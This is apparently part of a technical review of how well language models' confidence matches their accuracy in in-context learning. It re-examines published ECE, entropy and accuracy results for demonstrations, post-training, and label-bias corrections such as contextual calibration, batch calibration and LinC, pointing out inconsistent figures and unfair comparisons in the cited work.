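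The results for CB, a three-label task, are even weaker. With eight demonstrations, LLaMA-30B had an accuracy of 0.796 and a mean confidence of 0.577. ECE must be at least the difference between the two, 0.219, but the main table lists 0.181. The appendix lists 0.359, which is possible. Without demonstrations, accuracy was 0.500 and mean confidence was 0.193, so ECE must be at least 0.307, but the tables list only 0.069 and 0.143. Either some of these numbers are wrong or they come from different runs. The test set was also tiny. The zero-shot accuracies on CB fit a set of 56 cases, for which a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.13 with ten evenly filled bins.

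### What the fall in entropy measures

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the entropy and confidence of LLaMA-30B's predictions on three tasks.

| Demonstrations | AGNews entropy | AGNews confidence | CB entropy | CB confidence | DBPedia entropy | DBPedia confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.920 | 0.214 | 3.857 | 0.193 | 4.105 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.821 | 1.266 | 0.566 | 1.438 | 0.578 |
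| 4 | 0.595 | 0.819 | 0.935 | 0.629 | 0.848 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.444 | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.577 | 0.718 | 0.671 |

Almost all the change comes with the first demonstration. The zero-shot AGNews entropy is calculated over the vocabulary, so part of the drop comes from the model learning which words are allowed.

Under the split described in the previous section, the choice among AGNews's four labels (World, Sports, Business and Technology) can contribute at most 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, to vocabulary entropy. Vocabulary entropy on AGNews fell by 3.270 between zero and one demonstration. If the figures are in nats, at least 1.884 of that fall, or 58%, came from something other than the choice among labels. If they are in bits, the minimum is 1.270, or 39%.

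After the first demonstration, entropy and ECE no longer change together. On AGNews, entropy fell by nearly a third between one demonstration and eight, while ECE rose slightly, from 0.043 to 0.047. The model's confidence and accuracy increased together, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

Entropy and confidence can also fall together, as they did on CB and DBPedia between four and eight demonstrations. As in the three-label example in the previous section, this can happen when a model assigns less probability to unlikely answers but splits the rest more evenly between the top two.

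Models with long context windows can take hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (2025) studied such prompts and found that uncertainty kept falling as examples were added, mainly in the part it classifies as epistemic. The models put more probability on the correct answer, and the gap between it and the wrong answers grew. This improves NLL but does not show that confidence matches accuracy, because a model can move probability to the right answer on most questions while becoming far too confident in a wrong answer on the rest.

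### Repeating one demonstration

A longer prompt contains more information about the task, but it also repeats the format more often. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with LLaMA-7B on SST-2. They used ordinary prompts with different reviews, prompts that repeated one review and its label, and prompts that repeated one review but gave its label only once.

| Prompt | Accuracy, 2 shots | ECE, 2 shots | Accuracy, 4 shots | ECE, 4 shots | Accuracy, 8 shots | ECE, 8 shots |
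|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reviews | 0.877 | 0.132 | 0.917 | 0.108 | 0.954 | 0.064 |
| One review and label repeated | 0.693 | 0.155 | 0.801 | 0.117 | 0.820 | 0.111 |
| One review repeated, one label | 0.668 | 0.208 | 0.657 | 0.220 | 0.607 | 0.219 |

All three start from the same one-shot result, an accuracy of 0.740 and an ECE of 0.098. Eight copies of one labelled review raised accuracy to 0.820 without adding any information about what makes a review positive. Different reviews raised it to 0.954. Measured from 0.740, more than a third of that gain came from repetition alone. But another table in the paper gives a one-shot accuracy of 0.799 for the same model and task, and from that starting point repetition would have added only 0.021.

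The benefit of varied examples is much clearer. With eight shots, using different reviews gave accuracy 13 percentage points higher than repeating the same pair, and an ECE a little over half as large. Repeating a review without its label gave worse accuracy and ECE than a single demonstration.

The results for the repeated prompts only partly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that ECE first rises and then falls there as well. With the repeated pair, ECE peaked at two shots and was still above its one-shot value at eight. With the unlabelled repeats, it rose to about 0.22 and stayed there.

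### Does ECE fall steadily with more examples?

According to Zhang and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that ECE fell steadily as the number of demonstrations grew. Zhang and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that models smaller than 30 billion parameters may do badly with no demonstrations, and that ECE can then be higher with a few demonstrations than with none.

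The paper's results support this for classification. Zero-shot ECE on SST-2 is low because LLaMA can barely do the task and its confidence is correspondingly low. From one demonstration to eight, ECE falls at every step for all three model sizes (0.142 to 0.064 for 7B, 0.134 to 0.053 for 13B and 0.163 to 0.080 for 30B). A model that can already do the task without demonstrations does not start with a misleadingly low ECE.

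This only partly reconciles the two papers, because LLaMA-30B's ECE was flat on AGNews after the first demonstration and was higher on CommonsenseQA with eight demonstrations than with one. A steady fall in ECE is therefore plausible for a capable model that answers directly, but there is no reason to assume it will occur on a new task.

According to the abstract of the 2023 workshop version of *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may get worse with larger models and more examples. But according to the 2024 version, larger models and more examples can both improve it.

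### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights using labelled examples, is the main alternative to putting those examples in the prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of learning from limited data in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*. They concluded that in-context learning does not consistently improve calibration, and that the relation between accuracy and calibration depends on whether the model has already seen the data in training. A low ECE on a well-known public dataset is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a developer's own data, which the model has probably never seen.

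### Random and similar demonstrations in current models

Dhar and colleagues tested four newer models. They ran three open-weight models (Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B) on eight classification tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of those tasks. Before any correction, accuracy typically rose with more demonstrations, but ECE improved only mildly on average. The open-weight models' mean ECE was 19.0% over prompts with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 18.1% over prompts with 5 to 15.

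Results on single tasks were less regular than the average. On When2Call, where a model must decide whether to call an external tool, ECE got worse as demonstrations were added, although accuracy stayed stable. On a set of toxic comments from Wikipedia, ECE still fluctuated at the largest numbers of demonstrations.

The choice of demonstrations had a larger effect than their number. Dhar and colleagues compared random examples with the nearest neighbours of each test input. To find the neighbours, they used a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and picked the training examples whose lists pointed in the most similar direction. Similar examples lowered average smooth ECE in every model:

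| Model | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 8.3% |

The task-by-task results for Phi-4-mini suggest why.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, similar | ECE, random | ECE, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a spoken command | 60 | 58.5% | 83.0% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
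| Which tool to use | 47 | 61.8% | 84.4% | 23.0% | 9.4% |
| Type of harmful prompt | 15 | 26.4% | 55.2% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 69.7% | 70.6% | 21.8% | 18.3% |
| Whether to call a tool | 3 | 52.6% | 53.3% | 36.4% | 33.1% |
| Counterfactual reviews | 2 | 78.0% | 76.6% | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The largest improvements are on tasks with many labels. When there are 60 labels, a few randomly chosen demonstrations leave most of them out, while the input's nearest neighbours probably include the right one. Accuracy then rises towards the model's confidence, which was already too high. In the first row, accuracy rose by 24.5 points but ECE fell by only 10.5. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence must have risen too, from about 80% to 94%.

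Similar examples can also do harm. In the task in the last row, the model must decide whether an Amazon review describes something that did not happen, such as a wish that the product had been better. ECE got worse in three of the four models, most in Gemma, where it rose from 14.2% to 18.9%. Qwen's ECE improved slightly, but the Brier score got worse in all four models. A review about the same kind of product doesn't much help the model spot a hypothetical statement, and may mislead it if the label differs. Dhar and colleagues do not test that explanation, though elsewhere in the paper they suspect that high similarity scores often reflect superficial resemblance.

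### Model size

A larger model is usually more accurate, but its ECE is not always lower. With four demonstrations on CommonsenseQA, the 7B, 13B and 30B LLaMA models had accuracies of 0.406, 0.562 and 0.644, and ECEs of 0.238, 0.310 and 0.283, respectively. On SST-2, the 30B model had the highest ECE of the three at every number of demonstrations tested.

Later results conflict on how much model size matters. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC, though the improvement levelled off among the largest. The confidence of the two smallest often barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that size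 made little difference to base models, which were remarkably well calibrated even at a billion parameters or fewer.

These two findings are based on different measures of confidence. Tao and colleagues gave the models detailed instructions for expressing uncertainty, which small models follow badly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* used the probabilities of the answers, after grouping different wordings of the same answer.

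### Post-training

Most people use post-trained models, and researchers usually find that post-training makes a model's confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the standard early reference, for the claim that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about three tuned relatives of LLaMA: Alpaca, which learned from written instructions, Vicuna, which learned from conversations, and LLaMA-2-Chat, which also had reinforcement learning from human preferences. They found the damage especially large on reasoning tasks. Their detailed results for classification are more mixed. Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat both start from LLaMA-2, and with eight demonstrations the 7B versions compare as follows. (RTE, like CB, asks whether one statement follows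 from another, but has only two labels.)

| Task | LLaMA-2 accuracy | LLaMA-2 ECE | LLaMA-2-Chat accuracy | LLaMA-2-Chat ECE | Vicuna accuracy | Vicuna ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.868 | 0.053 | 0.843 | 0.127 | 0.832 | 0.109 |
| RTE | 0.685 | 0.083 | 0.731 | 0.172 | 0.770 | 0.052 |
| SST-2 | 0.925 | 0.040 | 0.952 | 0.037 | 0.968 | 0.021 |

Tuning made both accuracy and calibration worse on AGNews. On SST-2 it improved both, and all three tuned models had a lower ECE than LLaMA-2 with every number of demonstrations from one to eight. With one demonstration, ECE was 0.180 for LLaMA-2 and 0.033 for LLaMA-2-Chat. This may be because tuning raises confidence, which helps calibration where the base model is underconfident, as LLaMA-30B was on SST-2, and hurts it elsewhere.

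Alpaca's results on CB are best ignored. The six accuracies match LLaMA-7B's on RTE in another table to three decimal places, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

Recent evidence that post-training harms calibration is strong for factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 queries. The base models each made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors, at most 0.5% of the queries, and most of their mistakes were low-confidence. Post-training raised ECE from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between ten and ten thousand views a month. The base models gave low probabilities to answers about unfamiliar subjects, whereas the post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of at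 least 95%.

It is less certain which stage of post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned on example answers, and one that was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour whichever of two answers people preferred. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that the first two stages use a proper scoring rule, which penalizes overstated probabilities on average, while DPO does not.

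*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that tuning on example answers can seriously harm calibration. It suggests that this training makes a model's internal representations of different prompts less varied. A proper loss therefore does not guarantee calibration on a new task, particularly when the tuning examples differ from the test cases. Label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below 100% for the correct token and shares the rest among the others, reduced ECE in every combination of model and dataset the paper tested, with little loss of accuracy.

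Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to the prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 and its chat version on several paraphrases of each question. Rewording explained a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Averaging over paraphrases barely improved the base model's calibration, which was already good on each wording. An ECE measured with one prompt is therefore less informative about the ECE with other prompts for the chat model than for the base model.

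Part of the effect may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is miscalibrated in general or only when it answers as the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A confidence score for a chat model should therefore state whether the prompt attributes the answer to the model or the user.

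Tao and colleagues found, contrary to most of this work, that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models of the same size. This held for all three of their confidence measures: a confidence score the model generated, the hedging in its wording as rated by another model, and a score computed from token probabilities.

None of the three is the probability of a label. The token score is the geometric mean over the whole response, which is mostly explanation. If the answer is one token with probability 0.60 and the other 49 tokens in the response each have probability 0.99, the score is 0.98. Tao and colleagues also discarded responses that did not follow the required format, which may distort the comparison with base models, since those are not trained to follow such instructions. Their result is good evidence that post-training helps a model express uncertainty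 on request, but it provides little evidence about label probabilities, which need to be tested for each tuned model on each task.

### Reasoning before answering

With four demonstrations that included explanations, LLaMA was overconfident on all four of Zhang and colleagues' reasoning tasks, with ECEs above 0.15 in most settings. In one CommonsenseQA question, about what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, the correct option is "analyse". The 7B, 13B and 30B models all chose a wrong option, and their confidence in it rose with size, from 0.50 to 0.87 to 0.97. Before answering, the 30B model wrote that a blind and paralysed person can go somewhere to see things.

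A few of the confident answers marked wrong are correct. Another question asks whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive. The 13B and 30B models wrote that Robin Williams had died in 2014 and answered "False", with confidences of 0.77 and 0.85, but the paper lists "True" as the correct answer. When the answer key is wrong, ECE counts a confident correct answer as overconfidence, so it helps to read some of the most confident errors before attributing them to the model.

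*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. This is compatible with the overconfidence Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA, because they measured the probability of an answer after the model had written an explanation, whereas the other paper measured its probability across all the explanations the model might write.

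Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every question, and its wrong attempts end in different answers. In each attempt it writes an explanation and then gives its answer a probability of 0.97, whatever the explanation was. Scored on single attempts, the model is badly overconfident, because it is right only 60% of the time. We could instead score its most common answer over many attempts, using the share of attempts that gave that answer as the confidence. The model is then underconfident by 0.40, because its most common answer is right on every question but has a confidence of only about 0.60.

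Models trained to reason at length appear better calibrated when they report their own uncertainty. Tao and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning mode and found lower ECE with it at every size. Across all the models they tested, those that reasoned had markedly lower ECE but only modestly higher AUROC. Their confidence was closer to their overall success rate, but only modestly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

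## Comparing methods that correct a prompt's label bias

Label-bias correction changes both a model's answers and its confidence in them. Researchers usually judge a correction by accuracy, and sometimes also by entropy or ECE. The same correction can look like an improvement on one of these measures but not on another.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were frequent in the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and label names that are common in ordinary text. When the demonstrations were three Positive reviews followed by one Negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of film reviews Negative. On DBPedia, whose 14 labels are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

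Label bias often simply shifts a model's probabilities toward one label. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave high Positive probabilities to both good and bad reviews, so the usual cut-off of 0.50 misclassified many bad reviews as Positive. A cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the model could tell the reviews apart. The difficulty is finding a better cut-off without labelled data.

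### Dividing by the prediction for an empty input

Contextual calibration divides the label probabilities for each input by those the same prompt produces for an empty input such as "N/A", then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the probabilities of Positive and Negative are (0.7, 0.3) for "N/A" and (0.6, 0.4) for a real review. Division gives 0.857 and 1.333, which rescale to about (0.39, 0.61), so the answer changes from Positive to Negative. With two labels, the method moves the cut-off for answering Positive from 0.50 to the empty input's probability of Positive, here 0.70.

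Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a hidden word. The choice of content-free input affects accuracy somewhat. On AGNews without demonstrations, accuracy was 48.5% before correction, 57.3% with "abc", 64.5% with "N/A" and 66.5% with the average of the three.

Contextual calibration helped most where the model's accuracy had been low. Without demonstrations, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

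Whether the corrected probabilities match accuracy is a separate matter. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, use Bayes' rule to split the error in a prompted prediction into two factors:

$$P^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, C)\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{P^*(x \mid y)}{P(x \mid y, C)}}_{\text{inputs given a label}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y \mid C)}}_{\text{label shares}}$$

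Here $P^*$ stands for the true probabilities, $P$ for the model's, and $C$ for the demonstrations. Contextual calibration estimates $P(y \mid C)$ with an empty input and divides by it. It leaves out the factor for inputs and assumes the labels are equally common. The result is therefore calibrated if the estimate of $P(y \mid C)$ is accurate, the labels are in fact equally common, and the model's distribution of inputs for each label is correct.

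If 90% of the reviews are positive, the second of these conditions fails. Multiplying the corrected odds in the example, 0.857 to 1.333, by the true odds of a positive review, 9 to 1, gives Positive a probability of 0.85, whereas contextual calibration gives it 0.39.

### Rescaling or softmax

Computing ECE also requires turning 0.857 and 1.333 back into probabilities. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives (0.39, 0.61). A softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each number before rescaling, gives (0.38, 0.62). Both methods always choose the same label, and in this example their confidences are almost equal.

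Rescaling and applying a softmax after the division can also give very different probabilities. Suppose an unbiased two-label prompt gives an answer a probability of 0.95. Dividing by (0.5, 0.5) and rescaling leaves it at 0.95, but dividing and applying a softmax lowers it to 0.86. If such answers are right 95% of the time, ECE is 0 with rescaling and 0.09 with the softmax. With an unbiased 14-label prompt, the softmax raises an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.98 if the rest is spread evenly over the other labels.

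Zhao and colleagues include a softmax in their general formula, but they pick the label directly from the divided probabilities, which is enough to measure accuracy. The documentation of their code, Zhao and Wallace's *few shot learning* (2021), describes results with and without the correction but does not mention ECE. Abbas and colleagues later used this code as a baseline and reported an ECE for it without stating which conversion they applied, so their ECE figures for contextual calibration, given below, depend on an unknown choice.

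### Estimating the preference from real inputs

An empty input is not always neutral. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, give the example of tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both texts are "N/A", they match perfectly, which biases the model towards "entailment". Another proposed substitute, random words from the task's own texts, also failed on this task, perhaps because chance connections between the words influenced the model.

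Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs, instead of from its prediction on an empty input. Suppose five reviews get Positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. The average is 0.70, so the method divides each review's Positive probability by 0.7 and its Negative probability by 0.3. Only the first two reviews are then labelled Positive, down from four. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and it can update the average as new inputs arrive.

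Zhou and colleagues describe dividing by each label's mean probability as equivalent to subtracting its mean log-probability, but the results differ slightly. If two reviews have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 for the same label, dividing by the mean puts the cut-off at 0.70, while subtracting the mean log-probability puts it at 0.75.

Batch calibration can also damage a model that was calibrated to begin with. If 90% of messages are harmless, a calibrated filter's average prediction is (0.9, 0.1), which reflects the mix of messages rather than a bias. Suppose one message has a 0.8 probability of being harmless. Dividing by the average prediction and rescaling reduces that to 0.31, so the filter flags the message with confidence 0.69, although 80% of such messages are harmless. Zhou and colleagues offer a version with one adjustable parameter, fitted on labelled data, which could weaken the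 correction here.

A single average works poorly when every input has its own demonstrations, because the model's label preference changes from one input to the next. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates this preference from the demonstrations themselves. Before the model reads each demonstration's label, it assigns that label a probability. The method uses the label's surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.11 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at 0.1. In the paper's experiments, adding a Positive demonstration to a fixed prompt moved the model's preference further towards Positive when the demonstration was more surprising. A small neural network, trained on labelled cases, uses the sequence of surprisals to compute an adjustment for each label.

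Tan and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using two Qwen2.5 models and three demonstrations that shared words with the input. These are the average accuracies:

| Correction | Uses labelled data beyond the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual calibration | No | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch calibration | No | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| LinC (described below) | Yes | 76.8% | 79.6% |
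| Surprise calibration | Yes | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Surprise calibration was never less accurate than the uncorrected model, and it was the most accurate method or tied for most accurate in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison did not measure ECE, so it does not show whether the new confidences are more reliable.

The results only partly support the explanation about matching texts. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy on the question-and-sentence task by 3.2 and 5.8 points for the two models. But it raised accuracy on paraphrase detection, where two copies of "N/A" also match perfectly, and lowered accuracy on spam detection, which involves only one text.

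Labels that span several tokens are a further problem for these corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore correct the length-normalized probability of the whole label. They report gains of up to 10% in F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

### Learning the correction from labelled examples

Linear Probe Calibration (LinC), the method of Abbas and colleagues, learns the correction instead of inferring it from an empty input:

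$$\tilde{\mathbf{p}} = \text{softmax}(A\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b})$$

The vector **p** holds the model's label probabilities, *A* is a matrix and **b** is a vector. To fit *A* and **b**, Abbas and colleagues put labelled examples in prompts formatted like the test prompts and record the model's probabilities. They then leave the language model unchanged and adjust only *A* and **b** by gradient descent to minimize cross-entropy, which here is the NLL of the correct labels. *A* and **b** start at zero, so every label gets the same probability before training.

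With two labels and rescaled probabilities, the formula reduces to a slope and an offset. If *p* is the original probability of Positive, the corrected one is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha p + \beta)}}$$

With α = 10 and β = −7, the cut-off is 0.70, as in the earlier example, and a review with a Positive probability of 0.60 becomes Negative with confidence 0.73. With α = 20 and β = −14, the cut-off is still 0.70, but the confidence is 0.88. The labelled examples determine how steep the curve should be. Contextual calibration, which uses no labelled examples, gives 0.61 for the same review and can't be used to tell which of the three confidences is closest to the truth.

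A learned slope can also be negative, which reverses the model's answers. Gundem and colleagues stress this advantage over methods that only move the cut-off. In their example, a two-label model is right 30% of the time. Moving the cut-off raises its accuracy to 50% at best, but also reversing the answers raises it to 80%. Their method learns a scale and an offset for each label. With a negative scale, it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on five-point sentiment from about 25% to 44%. The method needs no labelled data beyond the prompt, because it uses some of the demonstrations as a shorter prompt and the others as labelled test cases, then repeats this with different selections.

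### Accuracy and ECE compared

The main ECE results for LinC come from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, without demonstrations. This table sets them beside the accuracies from the same paper. (TREC sorts questions by type, and SST-5 is the five-point version of SST-2.)

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, contextual | Accuracy, LinC | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, contextual | ECE, LinC |
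|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 66.3% | 58.0% | 74.3% | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.046 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 33.7% | 40.7% | 46.0% | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| AGNews | 4 | 36.0% | 56.0% | 64.3% | 0.286 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| TREC | 6 | 24.7% | 40.0% | 70.7% | 0.293 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 19.7% | 48.0% | 69.3% | 0.271 | 0.228 | 0.050 |
| RTE | 2 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 56.7% | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

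LinC has the highest accuracy on all six datasets and the lowest ECE on four. Contextual calibration improves both measures on the four datasets with more than two labels but worsens both on the two-label datasets, more than tripling ECE on SST-2.

The TREC results show why methods should not be chosen by ECE alone. Contextual calibration has the lower ECE but answers only 40.0% of the 300 questions correctly, against LinC's 70.7%. A developer could later reduce LinC's ECE by adjusting its confidences without changing its answers, but the same adjustment would not correct any of contextual calibration's 180 wrong answers.

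Abbas and colleagues write that where LinC is not the best method, it comes second by a small margin. That is true on SST-5, where the difference is 0.004, but the difference on TREC is 0.05.

A low ECE is also not very informative about the uncorrected model on the two-label tasks. On RTE, the model was right 55.6% of the time. A program that gave the same answers with a constant confidence of 0.50 would have an ECE of 0.056, close to the reported 0.047. On SST-2, the uncorrected model looks well calibrated but misclassifies a third of the reviews.

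Several of the differences are too small to interpret. An example command in Abbas and colleagues' published code runs the SST-2 experiment on 300 test cases, and most of the other GPT-J accuracies are consistent with a test of that size. On 300 cases with ten equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated two-label model of similar accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.05 from noise alone. Although the paper does not report how many bins it used, LinC's apparent gains over the uncorrected model on SST-2 and RTE, 0.013 and 0.005, are too small to be evidence of better calibration. Its gains on the other four datasets are much larger.

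The results for Llama-2 13B, also without demonstrations, are similarly mixed. LinC had the lowest ECE on four of seven datasets, and contextual calibration had the lowest on two, SST-2 and AGNews. On RTE, the more accurate methods had higher ECE, though the differences are again small. Accuracy rose from 66.1% uncorrected to 67.5% with contextual calibration and 69.0% with LinC, while ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.047 and 0.060.

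### What the entropy histograms show

Abbas and colleagues begin their argument for LinC with entropy instead of ECE. They plot histograms of the entropy of each prediction, in bits, for GPT-2-XL and Llama-2 13B on SST-2, RTE, AGNews and Subj (classifying sentences as subjective or objective). Entropy is high before the correction and lower after it. They conclude that most uncorrected predictions were close to random guesses, and therefore unreliable even where accuracy was satisfactory.

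This argument is partly sound. A slight rewording of the prompt can change the predicted label when the probabilities are (0.52, 0.48), but probably won't when they are (0.95, 0.05). Abbas and colleagues suggest that high entropy may help explain why accuracy varies so much across prompt formats and demonstration orders.

But a model that is often wrong ought to be unsure, and its accuracy determines roughly how unsure. Suppose a two-label model's mean confidence equals its accuracy *a*. Its mean entropy in bits must then satisfy

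$$2(1-a) \;\leq\; \text{mean entropy} \;\leq\; H(a,\,1-a)$$

The upper limit applies when every prediction has the same confidence. The lower limit applies when the model is completely certain on some cases and completely undecided on the rest. The accuracies that the paper reports for GPT-2-XL give these ranges:

| Task and demonstrations | Accuracy before | Matching entropy | Accuracy with LinC | Matching entropy |
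|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, four | 66.3% | 0.67 to 0.92 | 87.1% | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| SST-2, eight | 57.2% | 0.86 to 0.98 | 79.1% | 0.42 to 0.74 |
| RTE, eight | 52.5% | 0.95 to 1.00 | 53.2% | 0.94 to 1.00 |

With eight demonstrations on SST-2, GPT-2-XL was close to guessing, so high entropy was appropriate for its poor predictions. LinC made the model much more accurate, so a fall in entropy was justified.

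Accuracy on RTE barely changed. A calibrated model's entropy would have stayed above 0.9 bits after the correction, so any marked fall in entropy would mean overconfidence. The histograms don't show whether a fall in entropy is justified, because sharpening the probabilities would also lower entropy without improving any answers.

The GPT-J results give a further reason for doubt, because some of the calibration error on TREC and DBPedia must come from overconfidence. In an underconfident bin, accuracy exceeds confidence, so the gap between them cannot be larger than the accuracy. Underconfident bins together can therefore add at most the overall accuracy to ECE. The uncorrected ECE is higher than that on both datasets, at 0.293 with an accuracy of 0.247 on TREC and 0.271 with an accuracy of 0.197 on DBPedia.

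A model can also remain underconfident after correction. On DBPedia, LinC brought Llama-2 13B to 90.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.112. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, 0.093, to the ECE, so the corrected model was still underconfident on some cases. Its entropy should have been lower on those cases, but detecting this requires comparing its predictions with the correct labels.

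The paper offers little direct comparison between entropy and ECE. It reports entropy histograms but no ECE for GPT-2-XL, and ECE but no histograms for GPT-J. It reports both for Llama-2 13B, whose ECE on RTE rose slightly while its entropy may have fallen, as the paper's general description suggests.

### How fair the comparison is

LinC is trained on labelled examples from the target task to minimize NLL, a proper scoring rule. Contextual calibration uses neither these examples nor this objective, so we would expect LinC to have a lower ECE.

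Abbas and colleagues write that LinC can work with as few as five labelled samples. But for the GPT-J results they call "zero-shot" because the prompts contain no demonstrations, they used 300 labelled samples each for AGNews, TREC and DBPedia, 100 each for SST-2 and RTE, and 30 for SST-5. The three largest improvements in accuracy were on the three datasets with the most labelled samples.

With that much data, developers have other options, including putting some of the examples in the prompt. Using GPT-2-XL and ten extra labelled examples, Abbas and colleagues compared fitting LinC to the examples with adding them to a prompt that already had four or eight demonstrations.

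| Task and original demonstrations | Ten more demonstrations, uncorrected | Ten more demonstrations, contextual | LinC fitted on the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, four | 68.9% | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| TREC, four | 35.9% | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Subj, four | 69.3% | 61.9% | 72.9% |
| SST-2, eight | 62.7% | 75.8% | 79.1% |
| TREC, eight | 40.5% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
| Subj, eight | 70.4% | 63.0% | 76.8% |

This is the fairest evidence in the paper because every method gets the same number of labelled examples. LinC is the most accurate in all six comparisons, beating the better alternative by 0.8 to 10.3 points. Some of these margins are small compared with the variation between sets of demonstrations. On TREC with eight demonstrations, LinC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The experiment did not measure ECE.

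LinC also had more settings to tune. For each experiment, Abbas and colleagues searched over the number of labelled examples, the number of passes through them and the step size, which ranged from 0.00001 to 20. They also tried different random seeds to find better demonstrations for the prompts used in fitting, and they list this dependence on demonstrations as a limitation. The choice of demonstrations cannot have affected the ECE results above, which used none, but the other settings could have.

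The paper does not specify which data it used to choose between these settings. If it used test results at all, the reported scores are too high. With 300 test cases and independent errors, the best of ten settings that each have a true accuracy of 70% would appear about four percentage points more accurate than it is. Similar settings make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would favour only the method that has settings to choose.

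A fairer test of calibration would give every method the same labelled examples, choose all settings on a separate set, and report NLL alongside ECE and accuracy. It should also include contextual calibration followed by a simple adjustment, such as temperature scaling, fitted on the same labelled examples. LinC's advantage in ECE might then shrink considerably, because contextual calibration would also have its confidence fitted to labelled data.

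## Comparing methods that rescale or average confidence

Recalibration usually changes a model's confidence but not its answers. Accuracy then stays the same, so how researchers judge a method depends entirely on how they measure calibration.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues turned temperature scaling, which adjusts the label probabilities with a single number *T*, into a recalibration method:

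1. Set aside some labelled cases and record the model's probabilities for every label.
2. Search for the *T* that gives the lowest NLL on those cases.
3. Apply the same *T* to every new prediction.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing the answer.

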